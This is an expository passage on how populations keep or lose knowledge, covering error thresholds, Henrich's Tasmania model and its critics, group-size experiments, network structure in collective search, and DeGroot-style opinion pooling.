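A population forgets what it knew when its members lose correct beliefs faster than others take them up. Suppose that a share *a* of the agents hold the true answer to a question, and that this answer has a copying advantage s over a wrong one. Selection then adds s·a(1 − a) to the share at each step, as before. Now let each agent who holds the truth lose it with probability ν per step, usually through a copying error, an unintended change made while copying. The share changes by

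s·a(1 − a) − ν·a = a·[s(1 − a) − ν]

The fraction a of agents who hold the truth stops changing when the bracket is zero, at a = 1 − ν/s. With s = 0.1 and ν = 0.02, 80% of the agents hold the truth in the long run, whether 10% or all of them held it at first. If ν is greater than s, the bracket is negative for every value of a, and the truth dies out even though agents prefer it whenever they compare the two answers.

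Rediscovery can keep the truth from dying out without making it common. With s = 0.1 and ν = 0.12, the truth disappears without rediscovery. If 0.1% of the agents who lack it discover it at each step, about 4% hold it at any time. Most discoverers lose it before enough others have copied them.

The formula describes a large population. In a group of ten, the eight or so agents who hold the truth may all lose it by chance, and selection then cannot spread it because no agent is left to copy it from.

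### Knowledge with many parts

Recipes and methods for building canoes have many parts, and a mistake in one part can spoil the result. If a learner gets each part wrong with probability 0.01, the learner copies a hundred-part method without error with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how much information self-copying molecules can preserve under such conditions. In terms of knowledge, suppose that the complete version of a method attracts σ times as many learners as any damaged version. Let the method have L parts, and let u be the probability of error for each part. When the complete version is rare, each person who holds it has σ learners on average, of whom σ(1 − u)^L get everything right. The complete version persists only if this number is greater than 1, which means that L must be smaller than about

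ln σ / u

This limit, the error threshold, is about 69 parts for a twofold advantage (σ = 2) and u = 0.01. The table shows how the share of people with a complete version falls as the method gains parts, assuming copying errors never repair a damaged version.

| Parts | Copies that are intact | People with the complete version in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 81% |
| 20 | 82% | 64% |
| 40 | 67% | 34% |
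| 60 | 55% | 9% |
| 80 | 45% | none |

Reducing copying errors raises the limit much more than increasing the complete version's advantage in attracting learners. Cutting the error rate to a tenth allows about 690 parts. Allowing that many parts at the original error rate would require the complete version to attract about a thousand times as many learners as a damaged one.

Eigen's threshold assumes that all damaged versions are equally unattractive. If people can instead see the benefit of each part on its own, selection and error balance separately for each part, and the number of parts no longer matters. With s = 0.1 and an error rate of 0.01, 90% of people hold any given part. If errors in different parts are independent, only about one person in 38,000 has all hundred parts right, but the population as a whole still has every part.

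### Where the analogy with genes fails

Learners can sometimes repair a copying error by testing the result. A cook who left the salt out of a soup, for example, can taste the mistake and correct it. This kind of repair is guided mutation, and it works only for errors whose effects the learner can notice and trace to their cause. Cells also repair many copying errors in their DNA, but they do it by comparing the two strands, without testing whether the gene works.

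Teachers can also correct mistakes before they spread. If a teacher catches nine errors out of ten, the error rate for each part falls from 1% to 0.1%, and 90% of pupils learn all hundred parts. Writing also helps, because later learners can go back to an old text instead of relying on a copy of a copy. The language-model agents that could consult the complete record of earlier lives benefited from this.

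People can also learn from several models. Suppose a learner copies the method separately from three people and, for each part, adopts the version that at least two of the copies share. At least two copies get a given part wrong only 0.03% of the time, so the learner gets all hundred parts right 97% of the time, and the error threshold rises to about 2,300 parts. These figures assume that all three people have the complete version and that the learner's errors are independent. If the three learned from the same mistaken teacher, comparing their versions won't reveal the teacher's mistakes.

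### Copying the best performer

Some knowledge is better described as a level of skill than as a list of parts. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled a population of N learners who all try to copy its most skilled member. Most end up less skilled than this person, but a few do better, through luck or experiment. Their skill levels follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail toward high values. Its peak lies α below the skill of the person they copied, and β determines how widely the learners differ. (This α is unrelated to the pull toward the truth.)

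Two quantities determine whether average skill rises:

1. The best of N learners is β·ln N above the average, so copying that person raises skill by this much if the copies are perfect.
2. The average copy falls short of the best performer by α − 0.577β. The number 0.577 is Euler's constant, which appears because the long tail lifts the average above the peak.

Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the average change in skill per generation:

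−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill therefore grows only if N is greater than

e^(α/β − 0.577)

This critical population size is about 83 for a skill with α/β = 5, 616 for one with α/β = 7 and 4,550 for one with α/β = 9. Errors that everyone makes increase α and lower skill, while errors that differ from person to person increase β and raise skill, because the next generation copies only the luckiest result.

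A fall in population can therefore affect easy and difficult skills differently. If β = 1 and N falls from 4,000 to 1,000, a skill with α = 8 goes from improving by about 0.9 per generation to deteriorating by about 0.5. A skill with α = 5 continues to improve, but more slowly. Skill has no upper limit in this model, whereas near a fixed truth even the luckiest copying error can bring little improvement. So the model can represent progress toward the truth only while the population is still far from it.

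### The case of Tasmania

Henrich used the model to explain the history of technology in Tasmania. People had walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, but rising seas flooded the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' toolkit had only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs and several kinds of net.

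Some of the difference seems to come from losses. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools and fish bones both disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago, although one archaeologist has suggested that the older fish bones came from the stomachs of seals. Stone tools meanwhile improved slightly, as one would expect if they were easier to copy.

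Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact and leaves out children, older people and one sex, which gives 800 to 1,000 people learning any one skill. According to the formula, 800 learners can maintain skills with α/β up to about 7.3. But nobody had measured α or β for any of these skills, so the model shows how isolation could have caused the losses, but not that Tasmania's population was below the critical size for them.

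Henrich also argues against the view of some archaeologists that the missing tools were of little use in a cold maritime climate. The peoples of Tierra del Fuego had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing in a similar or harsher climate, and they kept in contact with larger groups to the north. He also rejects drift, the loss of a practice by chance in a small population, because he thinks people would have reinvented useful practices during the following millennia. In his model, people may reinvent a skill repeatedly, but it decays again each time, much as rediscovered truths do when ν exceeds s.

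### The dispute over population size

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, criticised Henrich's model and its use. They argue that the effect of population size depends on learners copying the best performer. In simulations where learners copied their parents or the majority, larger populations were no more skilled. When learners copied at random, population size had an effect only within a certain range. They interpret ethnographic studies as showing that people in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents. The shape of the error distribution matters less. Vaesen's earlier simulations, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), replaced the Gumbel distribution with a normal one and largely reproduced Henrich's results, though with a somewhat lower risk of loss.

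In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied that copying only from parents is a special case. In Henrich's original article, learners could already copy the best performer with probability p and their parents otherwise. This multiplies the average change in skill by p, which slows both gains and losses but doesn't change the critical population size as long as p is above zero. They also cite evidence that people first learn from their parents and later switch to others who do better.

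The claim about the critical size holds only if children copy their parents with no average loss. If they lose as much as other learners do, the population must be larger, but at most 1/p times as large, because at that size the learners who copy the best performer are numerous enough by themselves. Even occasional copying of the best performer can therefore make population size matter, which supports the reply on this point.

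The criticism of the Tasmanian case is harder to answer. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which Vaesen and colleagues consider harder to make, although Henrich had described the canoes as crude rafts. If the only certain loss was an easy skill, the Tasmanian record does not show the pattern the model predicts. Henrich and colleagues left Tasmania to a separate paper and pointed out that their theory does not depend on this one case.

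Comparisons between societies have given mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause, such as the risk of food shortage. Two found that larger populations had more complex technology, and six did not. Henrich and colleagues object that the negative studies used census figures for groups in close contact with their neighbours, whereas the theory concerns the number of people who share information. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a census is much easier to obtain than a count of who learns from whom.

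The evidence is better for societies that produce their own food. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) studied 40 groups of farmers and herders and found that larger populations had more tools and more complex ones, even after allowing for the risk of resource failure. Vaesen and colleagues warn that such correlations may have another cause. Larger societies can support specialists, who have more time to practise, and this could make tools more complex even though fewer people learn each skill.

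### Group size in the laboratory

Experiments can vary how many people learners can choose to copy. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a 2013 experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of two, four, eight or sixteen. Over 15 rounds, each student drew either an arrowhead or a fishing net, which was harder to draw but could earn more points. Between rounds, students saw the others' scores and could watch how one of them had made their design. Larger groups developed more effective designs, according to Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures*. But Andersson and Read reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014) and concluded that larger groups did worse. Any such comparison has to allow for chance, because the best of sixteen students will usually beat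 the best of two even if nobody learns anything.

Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues ran two experiments, reported in *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, in which learners had access to either one or five members of the previous generation. In the first, beginners had to recreate a picture with image-editing software. Over ten generations, those with access to five people became steadily better, while those with access to one did not improve. The second experiment began with people trained to tie a set of knots, and skill declined faster when each learner had access to only one person. The second experiment is the closer test of Henrich's account of Tasmania because it starts with a skill and measures how quickly people lose it.

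Other experiments found no benefit from larger populations. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) asked 543 students to make paper planes that would fly as far as possible. In each chain of eight generations, participants saw the planes of one, two or four people from the previous generation. Others worked alone and built eight planes in succession.

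| Condition | Change in flight distance from first to eighth generation or attempt |
|---|---|
| Working alone | +1.38 m |
| One model | +1.21 m |
| Two models | +0.22 m |
| Four models | −0.23 m |

The larger groups had better planes to copy at the start, since the best of four first attempts usually flew farther than a single attempt. Participants in every condition copied long-flying planes more closely than others. But the more planes they saw, the less closely they copied any of them. Fay and colleagues suggest that seeing several planes at once overloaded people's working memory, though combining features of different planes could also explain the lower similarity. In Henrich's terms, α may have grown with N.

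Fay and colleagues suggest that the results may conflict because participants in the experiments by Derex and Muthukrishna could see everyone's score and choose to study only the best performer, whereas those in the paper-plane experiment had to look at every plane. Two earlier studies also found no effect of group size. One used paper planes and again showed participants all the models, and the other used folk tales. More models therefore seem to help mainly when learners can find the best one and ignore the rest. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, reported that groups made more complex virtual artefacts than isolated individuals could, particularly when social information was easy to acquire.

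Large groups may also settle on a local optimum if all their agents copy one leader. Henrich's model does not include this risk, because any improvement in skill there can lead to further improvement.

### Lasting gaps and errors in pooling opinions

Continuing errors can prevent a population from ever being completely right. When selection balances error, the share of agents who lack the truth is ν/s, which is small when errors are rare but never zero. A similar gap appears when the world changes and beliefs have to catch up. In *Coupling agent based simulation with dynamic networks analysis*, Dugdale, Bellamine Ben Saoud and colleagues (2019) simulated 1,000 or more agents who wander around a grid and each belong to one of two groups. When agents meet, they tell each other which group everyone they know belongs to. If their information conflicts, they keep the more recent.

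When nobody changed groups, every agent learned every other agent's group long before all of them had met. When agents changed groups at random, even a very low rate of change left a permanent gap between what agents believed and the actual memberships. The gap was wider in larger populations, which Dugdale and colleagues attribute to each agent having more memberships to keep up to date. Letting agents overhear conversations from farther away widened the gap at first, because outdated information also travelled faster, and only later helped to correct errors.

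Dugdale and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a rate of change below 0.01 does no harm in a sparse population. The two findings are compatible if the gap is too small to matter at such low rates. For example, if each membership changes with probability 0.001 per step and the news takes 50 steps to reach a typical agent, about 5% of beliefs are out of date at any time.

Errors can also occur when agents pool what others tell them, and a moderate amount of this error can improve accuracy. Reina, Njougouo and colleagues (2024), in *Speed-accuracy trade-offs in best-of-n collective decision making*, studied a population choosing between a better option A and a worse option B. Agents vote for their current option, and vote more often the better it is. An agent that makes no pooling errors counts all the votes and adopts the majority's choice. With a pooling error of 1, an agent in effect copies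 one random vote. With very large errors, it ignores the votes and picks either option with equal probability.

Suppose B is 90% as good as A and only 20% of the agents favour A. These agents vote slightly more often than the others, so A gets about 22% of the votes. The table shows what happens next under the model's formula.

| Pooling error | Chance that an agent who updates chooses A | Long-run result |
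|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Everyone chooses B |
| 1 | 22% | Everyone chooses A |
| 2 | 34% | About half choose each option |

Agents who count votes perfectly settle permanently on whichever option starts with more votes, as strong conformists do. When agents copy one random vote instead, A gains a little at every step, whatever its share. Larger errors keep moving agents back to the less popular option, so the population never agrees.

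Reina and colleagues proved that, in a very large population, A wins from any mixed starting point if the pooling error lies between Q and 1/Q, where Q is B's quality divided by A's. For Q = 0.9, this range runs from 0.9 to about 1.11. It widens to between 0.5 and 2 if B is half as good as A, and shrinks to almost nothing if the options are nearly equal. Simulations with 500 agents agreed well with these predictions. Agents who make moderate errors are more accurate than agents who count every vote, but take longer to reach a consensus.

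## Networks when the problem has many local optima

When everyone in a group copies its best-scoring member, the whole group can get stuck on one local optimum. Two remedies are to copy less often and to limit whom each agent can see, so that a leading solution takes longer to reach everybody. Lazer and Friedman (2005) simulated such limits in *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* and found that, on complex problems, a network that spreads information quickly gives better results at first but worse results in the long run. Their 2007 article on the same subject, *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, started a long dispute, because some later experiments confirmed the claim and others contradicted it.

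Researchers usually measure a network's efficiency by its average path length, the number of links on the shortest route between two agents, averaged over all pairs. This length is 1 in a fully connected network and about 34 in a chain of 100 agents who see only their immediate neighbors. In that chain, a solution found at one end takes 99 rounds to reach the other.

Lazer and Friedman's agents search a rugged landscape for the string with the highest score. In each round, an agent copies the whole string of its highest-scoring contact if that contact's score is higher than its own. Otherwise it tries changing one bit and keeps the change if its score rises. Lazer and Friedman compared a fully connected network with sparse ones in which agents see only their nearest neighbours. Shorter paths between agents helped them early on but harmed them later, and more frequent communication had the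 same effect.

### How slow copying can lead to better answers

The argument for inefficient networks goes as follows:

1. An agent that copies another's string abandons its own line of search.
2. In an efficient network, the best early string reaches everyone within a few rounds, so the group continues with one search instead of many.
3. On a rugged problem, the best early string usually leads to a local optimum and not to the truth.
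4. In an inefficient network, agents far from the early leader keep searching elsewhere in the meantime, and some of them may reach a higher score.
5. The better string then spreads to everyone, because each agent that sees it copies it.

The inefficient network thus creates transient diversity, in which agents differ for long enough to test the alternatives before they converge. Suppose, for example, that a search from a random string ends at the truth 10% of the time and at a local optimum otherwise. The table shows how the outcome for 100 agents depends on how many separate searches they complete before they start copying each other.

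| | Chance that at least one agent finds the truth | Expected share of agents who end with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone copies at once (1 search) | 10% | 10% |
| 5 searches, then copying | 41% | 41% |
| 10 searches, then copying | 65% | 65% |
| 20 searches, then copying | 88% | 88% |
| 100 searches, no copying | more than 99.9% | 10% |

The first row slightly underestimates how well agents do when they copy at once, because they start from the best of 100 random strings rather than an average one. But the table still shows why a group needs both separation and contact. A group whose agents never copy almost certainly includes at least one who is right, but the 90 or so who are wrong never benefit from it.

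The benefit of delay disappears if the problem has only one optimum, because every search then succeeds. The benefit also requires that agents copy the best scorer they can see and that the better string has enough time to spread.

### Two experiments with opposite results

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, tested the claim on people in 256 web-based experiments with groups of 16. Players had 15 rounds to search a map for hidden oil. Between rounds they saw where three other players had searched and what they had earned. The map had one main peak and many smaller ones, a landscape that should favour slow networks. Groups that shared information did better on average than people who searched alone. But among the eight networks compared, the efficient ones, which spread information faster, did better than the inefficient ones, and their players also explored more.

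*Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008) reports an earlier experiment in which participants guessed numbers and saw their neighbours' guesses and scores. Networks with local cliques did better on problems that needed broad exploration, while networks with more long-range links did better on problems that needed less exploration.

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, found a clear advantage for inefficient networks. They recruited 180 people with training in statistics and gave them a prediction problem, such as forecasting a company's weekly sales. Participants had to choose which of 14 variables to include in a statistical model, which allowed 16,384 possible models. The score rewarded a close fit to the data but penalised extra variables, and a variable might be useful only in combination with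 another. As a result, the problems had between 9 and 16 local optima.

In each of 15 one-minute rounds, a participant added one variable, removed one, or copied someone else's whole model. Each of the eight trials compared two groups with the same problem and starting models. Seven trials used groups of ten and one used groups of twenty. In one group of each pair, everyone was connected to everyone else and saw the four best models on a leaderboard. In the other, participants were connected in a ring and saw the models of their four nearest neighbours.

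After one round, 64% of the members of the fully connected groups had copied the best model available, and these groups' average score was 69% better than that of the ring groups. By the end, the ring groups were ahead in all eight trials, in both their average score and their best model. If the network made no difference, either type of group would lead in all eight trials once in 128 experiments. The ring groups' best model was 20% better on average than the fully connected groups' best, and in four trials it was the best possible model, which no fully connected group found.

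Participants in the two conditions chose to explore equally often, but the ring groups tried 36% more distinct models. Their members were spread over more of the landscape, so their searches overlapped less. This is good evidence for the middle steps of Lazer and Friedman's argument as well as its conclusion.

The ring's advantage was consistent across groups of people, but Brackbill and Centola's eight trials used only three data sets. Five of the trials used the same sales data with the variables in a different order, and these five included all four trials in which a ring group found the best possible model.

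### What could explain the difference

The experiments differ in design as well as in network. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, point out that Mason and Watts's players could try any point on the map. A player on a minor peak could therefore find a better one with a single distant guess. Brackbill and Centola's participants could change only one variable at a time, and the platform undid any change that lowered their score. It also notified them when a contact had a better model.

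These restrictions make people behave much like Lazer and Friedman's agents. The experiment therefore shows how a network affects people who search in small steps and accept only improvements, but not how often people would search that way without the restrictions.

The networks may also be hard to compare by their labels. In a group of 16 where each player sees three others, at most three players are one step away and six are two steps away, so the average path is at least 2.2 steps. Brackbill and Centola's inefficient network, a ring of ten, has an average path of 1.67. So even the most efficient network Mason and Watts could have used was slower, by this measure, than one that counted as slow in the other experiment. Both results could be right if full connection is too fast and networks with long paths are too slow. But neither experiment covers the whole range, and the ring of twenty,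 with an average path of 2.89, also beat full connection.

Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, propose that the effect of a network depends on how people copy. They simulated 100 agents for 200 rounds on landscapes of 15-bit strings. In the main comparison, each agent looked at three of its contacts and considered either the string of the best one or the most common string among them. If that string scored higher than its own, the agent adopted it. Otherwise, it tried changing one bit of its own string. Barkoczi and Galesic ran both rules on ten networks.

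On rugged problems, inefficient networks gave better results when agents followed the best contact, and efficient networks gave better results when agents followed the most common string. A better string can spread much more slowly when agents follow popularity. If 10% of a large, fully connected population hold a new and better string, an agent that looks at three others has a 27% chance of seeing it at least once, but only a 2.8% chance of finding it in the majority. A slow network helps agents who follow the best contact because they otherwise spread solutions too quickly. Agents who follow popularity already preserve diversity, so they benefit from a fast network that spreads what they find.

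In every network, following popularity gave higher final scores than following the best. Conformity can prevent a rare truth from spreading, but these agents never adopt a popular string that scores worse than their own, so a false majority cannot lower their scores. On problems with a single optimum, following the best was faster.

Barkoczi and Galesic found the same reversal on the kind of landscape Mason and Watts used. They also point out that Mason and Watts's players were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their contacts shared, compared with one that only a single contact held. This fits the explanation that players followed popularity but does not prove it, because good solutions attract more followers, so a popular solution often scores highly too. Brackbill and Centola similarly complain that participants in earlier experiments could not clearly tell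 popularity from quality.

### Finding facts and finding solutions

Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, suggest looking at clustering, the extent to which a person's contacts are also in contact with each other. In their experiment, groups of 16 worked on a problem that required them to find facts and propose theories that combined the facts into an answer. The experimenters recorded the two kinds of search separately.

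In clustered networks, participants gathered more varied facts but proposed less varied theories. People who know what their contacts have already found can look for something else, but they tend to adopt their contacts' interpretations if they know those too. Shore and colleagues give the example of market analysts, who can decide what data to collect next more easily when they share data on unemployment and credit. Before the financial crisis of 2008, analysts also shared the view that the level of debt in the American mortgage market was sustainable.

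Most of the models here involve only the search for solutions. Shore and colleagues argue that, for this search, Lazer and Friedman's results are more consistent with Mason and Watts's when the networks are compared by clustering. A fully connected network is completely clustered and a chain is not clustered at all, so Lazer and Friedman's agents explored less in the more clustered network. Mason and Watts's players also explored less in more clustered networks, even though those were the inefficient ones.

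Brackbill and Centola's results also fit this reading, since half the possible links between a person's contacts exist in their ring network and all of them exist in their fully connected one. The 2008 number-guessing experiment fits less well, because local cliques helped with exactly the problems that required broad exploration. In Barkoczi and Galesic's simulations, the effect of clustering also depended on how people copied. More clustered networks did better under one copying rule and worse under the other, as did networks with longer paths.

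### Groups that meet only occasionally

Diversity can help because one of several searches may turn out best, and also because separate discoveries can be combined. Derex and Boyd tested the second possibility with a game in which players tried to develop a remedy for a virus. Each player had 72 trials, and each trial combined three ingredients. Players started with six ingredients, which allowed 56 possible combinations.

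Two of these combinations produced a new ingredient, A1 or B1. A1 led to better remedies and eventually to A2 and A3, while B1 led to B2 and B3. Going further required combining A3 and B3. A group that had made progress along one path had little reason to start on the other, because the early remedies there earned less than the ones it already had.

Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* reports that 144 students took part in groups of six, or twelve groups per condition if the conditions were equal in size. In fully connected groups, players saw the remedies of all five others after every trial. The other groups were split into three pairs, and players saw only their partner's remedies, except that from trial 36 onward a player occasionally visited another pair.

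| Share of groups that discovered | Fully connected | Three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 92% |
| B3 | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 0% | 58% |

The fully connected groups were ahead at first, but on average they produced their best remedy after only 35 trials. In almost 70% of cases, players adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery, so the whole group soon followed one path. Every group of pairs that discovered both A3 and B3 went on to combine them.

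Separating the pairs did not guarantee that they would explore different paths. In three groups, all three pairs took the same path and had nothing to combine. Chance alone would produce about this many such groups, since three pairs choosing at random between two paths all choose the same one a quarter of the time. In two other groups, the pairs started on different paths, but the less successful ones switched after contact, and the group never discovered both.

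*Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks* (Fang, Lee and Schilling, 2006) uses a simulation to show how much contact separate groups need. It changes March's model of an organisation so that members learn from each other instead of from a shared code. Members belong to groups of seven and hold beliefs about 100 yes-or-no questions. On any question where most of a member's better-performing contacts disagree with it, the member adopts their belief with 30% probability.

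The questions come in blocks of five, and a block earns five points only if all five answers are right. Because beliefs start out random and may be undecided, each member has a 1 in 243 chance of starting with any given block right. In more than half the groups of seven, nobody starts with a fully correct block. Everyone in those groups starts with a score of zero, so no one has a better member to copy.

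Completely isolated groups ended with an average score close to zero, and a fully connected organisation ended at about 37 out of 100. Scores were highest when about 10% of links led to random members of other groups and the rest stayed within each group. With more links between groups than this, members learned faster but ended with lower scores, because the differences between them disappeared sooner. Fang and colleagues compare this with the biologist Sewall Wright's theory that a species can escape a local optimum if it consists of many small, partly separate populations.

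Agents in this model make no discoveries, so links between groups only spread and recombine members' initial beliefs. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) adds invention and copying errors. Its agents improve cultural items step by step, and each improvement opens two further paths. An agent always builds on the most complex item it knows. It also copies items from others in its subgroup, but each level of complexity adds another chance of error. For example, if each learner copies a complex item correctly only 60% of the time, two learners both fail 16% of the time, while twenty almost never all fail.

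One large group therefore keeps its most complex items but explores too few paths. Dividing it into small subgroups lets it explore more paths, but the subgroups lose those items. Derex and colleagues found that accumulation was fastest when the population was moderately divided. The remedy game could not show that isolation causes such losses, because its players could copy a remedy without error.

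### Sharing skills instead of answers

In all these models, agents get finished answers from their contacts. Contacts can also help an agent improve its own answer. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) call this collaboration in *Copy or collaborate?* and model it on a rugged map of 100 × 100 cells. Each of the 16 agents has one of 100 skills, and each cell matches one skill. An agent knows the scores of the eight cells around it and of any cell within six units that matches its own skill. It moves to the best cell it knows.

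An agent that copies can also move to the position of its best contact. An agent that collaborates learns the scores of cells near its own position that match its contacts' skills, and may then move to a cell that nobody has visited. This kind of collaboration is a form of mutation because the agent's new belief state does not come from another agent. The contacts' skills make the mutation more likely to be an improvement.

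When agents only copied each other, their best solution was worse than when the same agents worked alone, because copying made them search less of the map, as in the calculation with 100 agents. Their average score was higher, however, because every agent benefited from the best solution the group found. Copying may therefore suit a group that needs every member to perform well, but not one that needs a single good design.

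Collaboration improved the best solution beyond what isolated agents found. A chain did better than a fully connected network when agents only copied, but worse when they only collaborated. The number of cells an agent can see helps explain this. Away from the edges of the map, an agent working alone knows the scores of about 9 surrounding cells, compared with about 11 when it collaborates with two neighbours in a chain and about 23 when it collaborates with 15 contacts. A cell that scores highest among 9 is less likely to score highest among 23, so well-connected collaborators get stuck less often.

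Pure collaboration left the weakest members behind because they could not copy the others' solutions. Even a little copying closed most of this gap in the long run. Collaborating first and copying later worked best. In a fully connected network, a single round of copying at the end brought everyone up to the best member's level.

Akçakır and colleagues say their model resolves the conflict between Lazer and Friedman's simulations and Mason and Watts's experiment. The model shows that such a conflict could arise from what people share, but there is no direct evidence that Mason and Watts's players collaborated in this sense. The players saw each other's positions and earnings, but did not assess positions for one another. Barkoczi and Galesic's explanation has somewhat better support because it draws on what the players copied.

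The main version of the model also doesn't limit how many contacts an agent can consult at a time. When Akçakır and colleagues added a limit, the advantage of frequent collaboration and dense networks shrank, but the reversal remained. They call for an experiment in which participants can only copy, to test whether slower communication then performs better. In Brackbill and Centola's experiment, which comes close to this design, the slower network performed better.

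### When each structure wins

The best number of links can also depend on group size. In *Influence of network topology on cooperative problem-solving systems*, Fontanari and Rodrigues (2015) placed the agents of Fontanari's NK simulations on rings and varied the number of neighbours they could see. The agents copied half the time. On a smooth landscape, more links always helped. On a landscape with 52 local optima, linking every agent to every other was best for groups of fewer than about ten. Groups of 20 to 2,000 agents with more than 15 neighbours each could do far worse than agents searching alone, and removing links helped them greatly.

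Brackbill and Centola's finding that groups of ten did better with fewer links does not necessarily conflict with this, because Fontanari and Rodrigues's agents keep any random change, even one that lowers their score. A small group of them can therefore wander away from a local optimum, which Brackbill and Centola's participants could not do. Agents who are less able to leave a local optimum depend more on others who have not yet reached it.

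The table gives the structure that the evidence favours under different conditions.

| Condition | Better structure |
|---|---|
| The problem has a single optimum | Efficient network |
| The group needs a fairly good answer quickly | Efficient network |
| The problem is rugged, there is plenty of time, and agents search in small steps and copy the best scorer | Inefficient network |
| Agents consider popular solutions but adopt only improvements | Efficient network |
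| Agents mainly lend each other their skills | Efficient network |
| The answer combines separate discoveries | Partly separate groups with occasional contact |
| Agents can only copy, and only the best member's answer counts | No contact until the searches are finished |

Experiments with people support the advantages of slow networks and of partly separate groups, but the evidence for the entries on popularity and on lending skills comes mainly from simulations.

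A group that can change its structure may avoid much of the conflict between speed and quality. The pairs in the remedy game worked apart for half the trials and then exchanged visits, and the collaborating agents did best when they delayed copying. If members can tell when their separate searches have stopped improving, they lose little by connecting fully then, because copying no longer interrupts a productive search.

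## Networks when the evidence is noisy

On a rugged problem, agents can see which of two answers scores higher. Noisy evidence makes this comparison uncertain, because a true belief can look false after a run of misleading results. A group then has to pool many unreliable observations. Its network affects whose errors most influence the group and, in some models, how many observations the group makes.

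DeGroot's 1974 model deals only with the weights. Every agent starts with a noisy estimate and receives no evidence afterwards. At each step, it averages the current opinions of the agents it listens to, which may include itself:

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

Here w_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j, and each agent's weights add up to 1. The weights stay fixed however far apart the opinions are, whereas agents with a confidence radius would stop listening. If every agent can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries, and opinions do not cycle forever, all agents converge on

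x* = Σ_i v_i x_i(0)

The number v_i is agent i's influence, its share in the final consensus. Each agent who listens to i contributes its own influence multiplied by the weight it gives i, and v_i is the sum of these contributions, so an agent is influential if influential agents trust it.

Suppose agent 1 divides its attention equally between agents 2 and 3, agent 2 listens only to agent 1, and agent 3 listens only to agent 2. Their influences are then 40%, 40% and 20%. If their opinions start at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, they agree on 0.54, although their initial mean was 0.6.

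### How influence affects accuracy

Suppose 101 agents start with independent errors that average zero and have a typical size (standard deviation) of σ. The consensus then has a typical error of

σ √(Σ v_i²)

If 101 agents have equal influence, the error is σ/√101, or about 0.10σ. If one agent has half the influence and the other hundred share the rest equally, the error is about 0.50σ, the same as for four agents with equal influence. Adding agents barely helps while one keeps half the influence. With 10,001 agents, the error is still about 0.50σ, compared with 0.01σ under equal influence.

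Golub and Jackson (2010) turned this into a general condition in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*. As a population grows, its consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero. The theorem assumes that starting opinions are independent and right on average.

One way to gain great influence is to have many contacts. If attention is mutual, and all agents keep the same weight on their own opinions and divide the rest equally among their contacts, an agent's influence is proportional to its number of contacts. The centre of a star network, where everyone else is linked only to the centre, has half of all link ends and therefore half the influence.

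A leader can become just as influential even when agents pay little attention to one another. Suppose each follower gives the leader 10% of its attention and keeps 90% for its own opinion, while the leader gives 10% to all its followers together. Golub and Jackson's formula puts the leader's influence at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1), or half, however many followers there are. The leader's influence depends on how much attention each follower gives it relative to how much it gives all of them together.

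Influence can also be indirect. In a long line where each agent gives 90% of its attention to the agent ahead and 10% to the one behind, the first agent ends up with about 89% of the influence, even though only one other agent listens to it directly.

Golub and Jackson proved that two conditions together rule out such cases in large populations. Small groups must not receive vastly more attention from everyone else than they give back, and they must pay at least some attention to the wider population. The leader violates the first condition, and the agents at the head of the line violate the second because they ignore nearly everyone behind them.

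In this model, faster agreement is not necessarily more or less accurate. The group reaches consensus in one step whether everybody weights all agents equally or everybody copies a single agent, but the consensus is accurate only with equal weights. Taking longer to agree has no benefit because no new evidence arrives in the meantime.

Many people have no opinion on a question until they hear someone else's. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends the model to such populations. The weight of an estimate then depends on how many agents are closest to its holder in the network, and on how many links those agents have. Even in a network that would pool everyone's estimates well in the original model, agents may end up using only a fraction of the available information.

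### Exchanging estimates in experiments

If everyone has equal influence, averaging opinions doesn't change their mean. Exchanging estimates should therefore make people's estimates more alike without making the crowd's mean more or less accurate. Two well-known experiments gave conflicting results on whether this happens.

For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues recruited 144 students in Zurich and tested them in twelve groups of twelve. The students answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, giving five successive estimates for each, and earned money for accurate ones. Between estimates, they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing about the others' answers.

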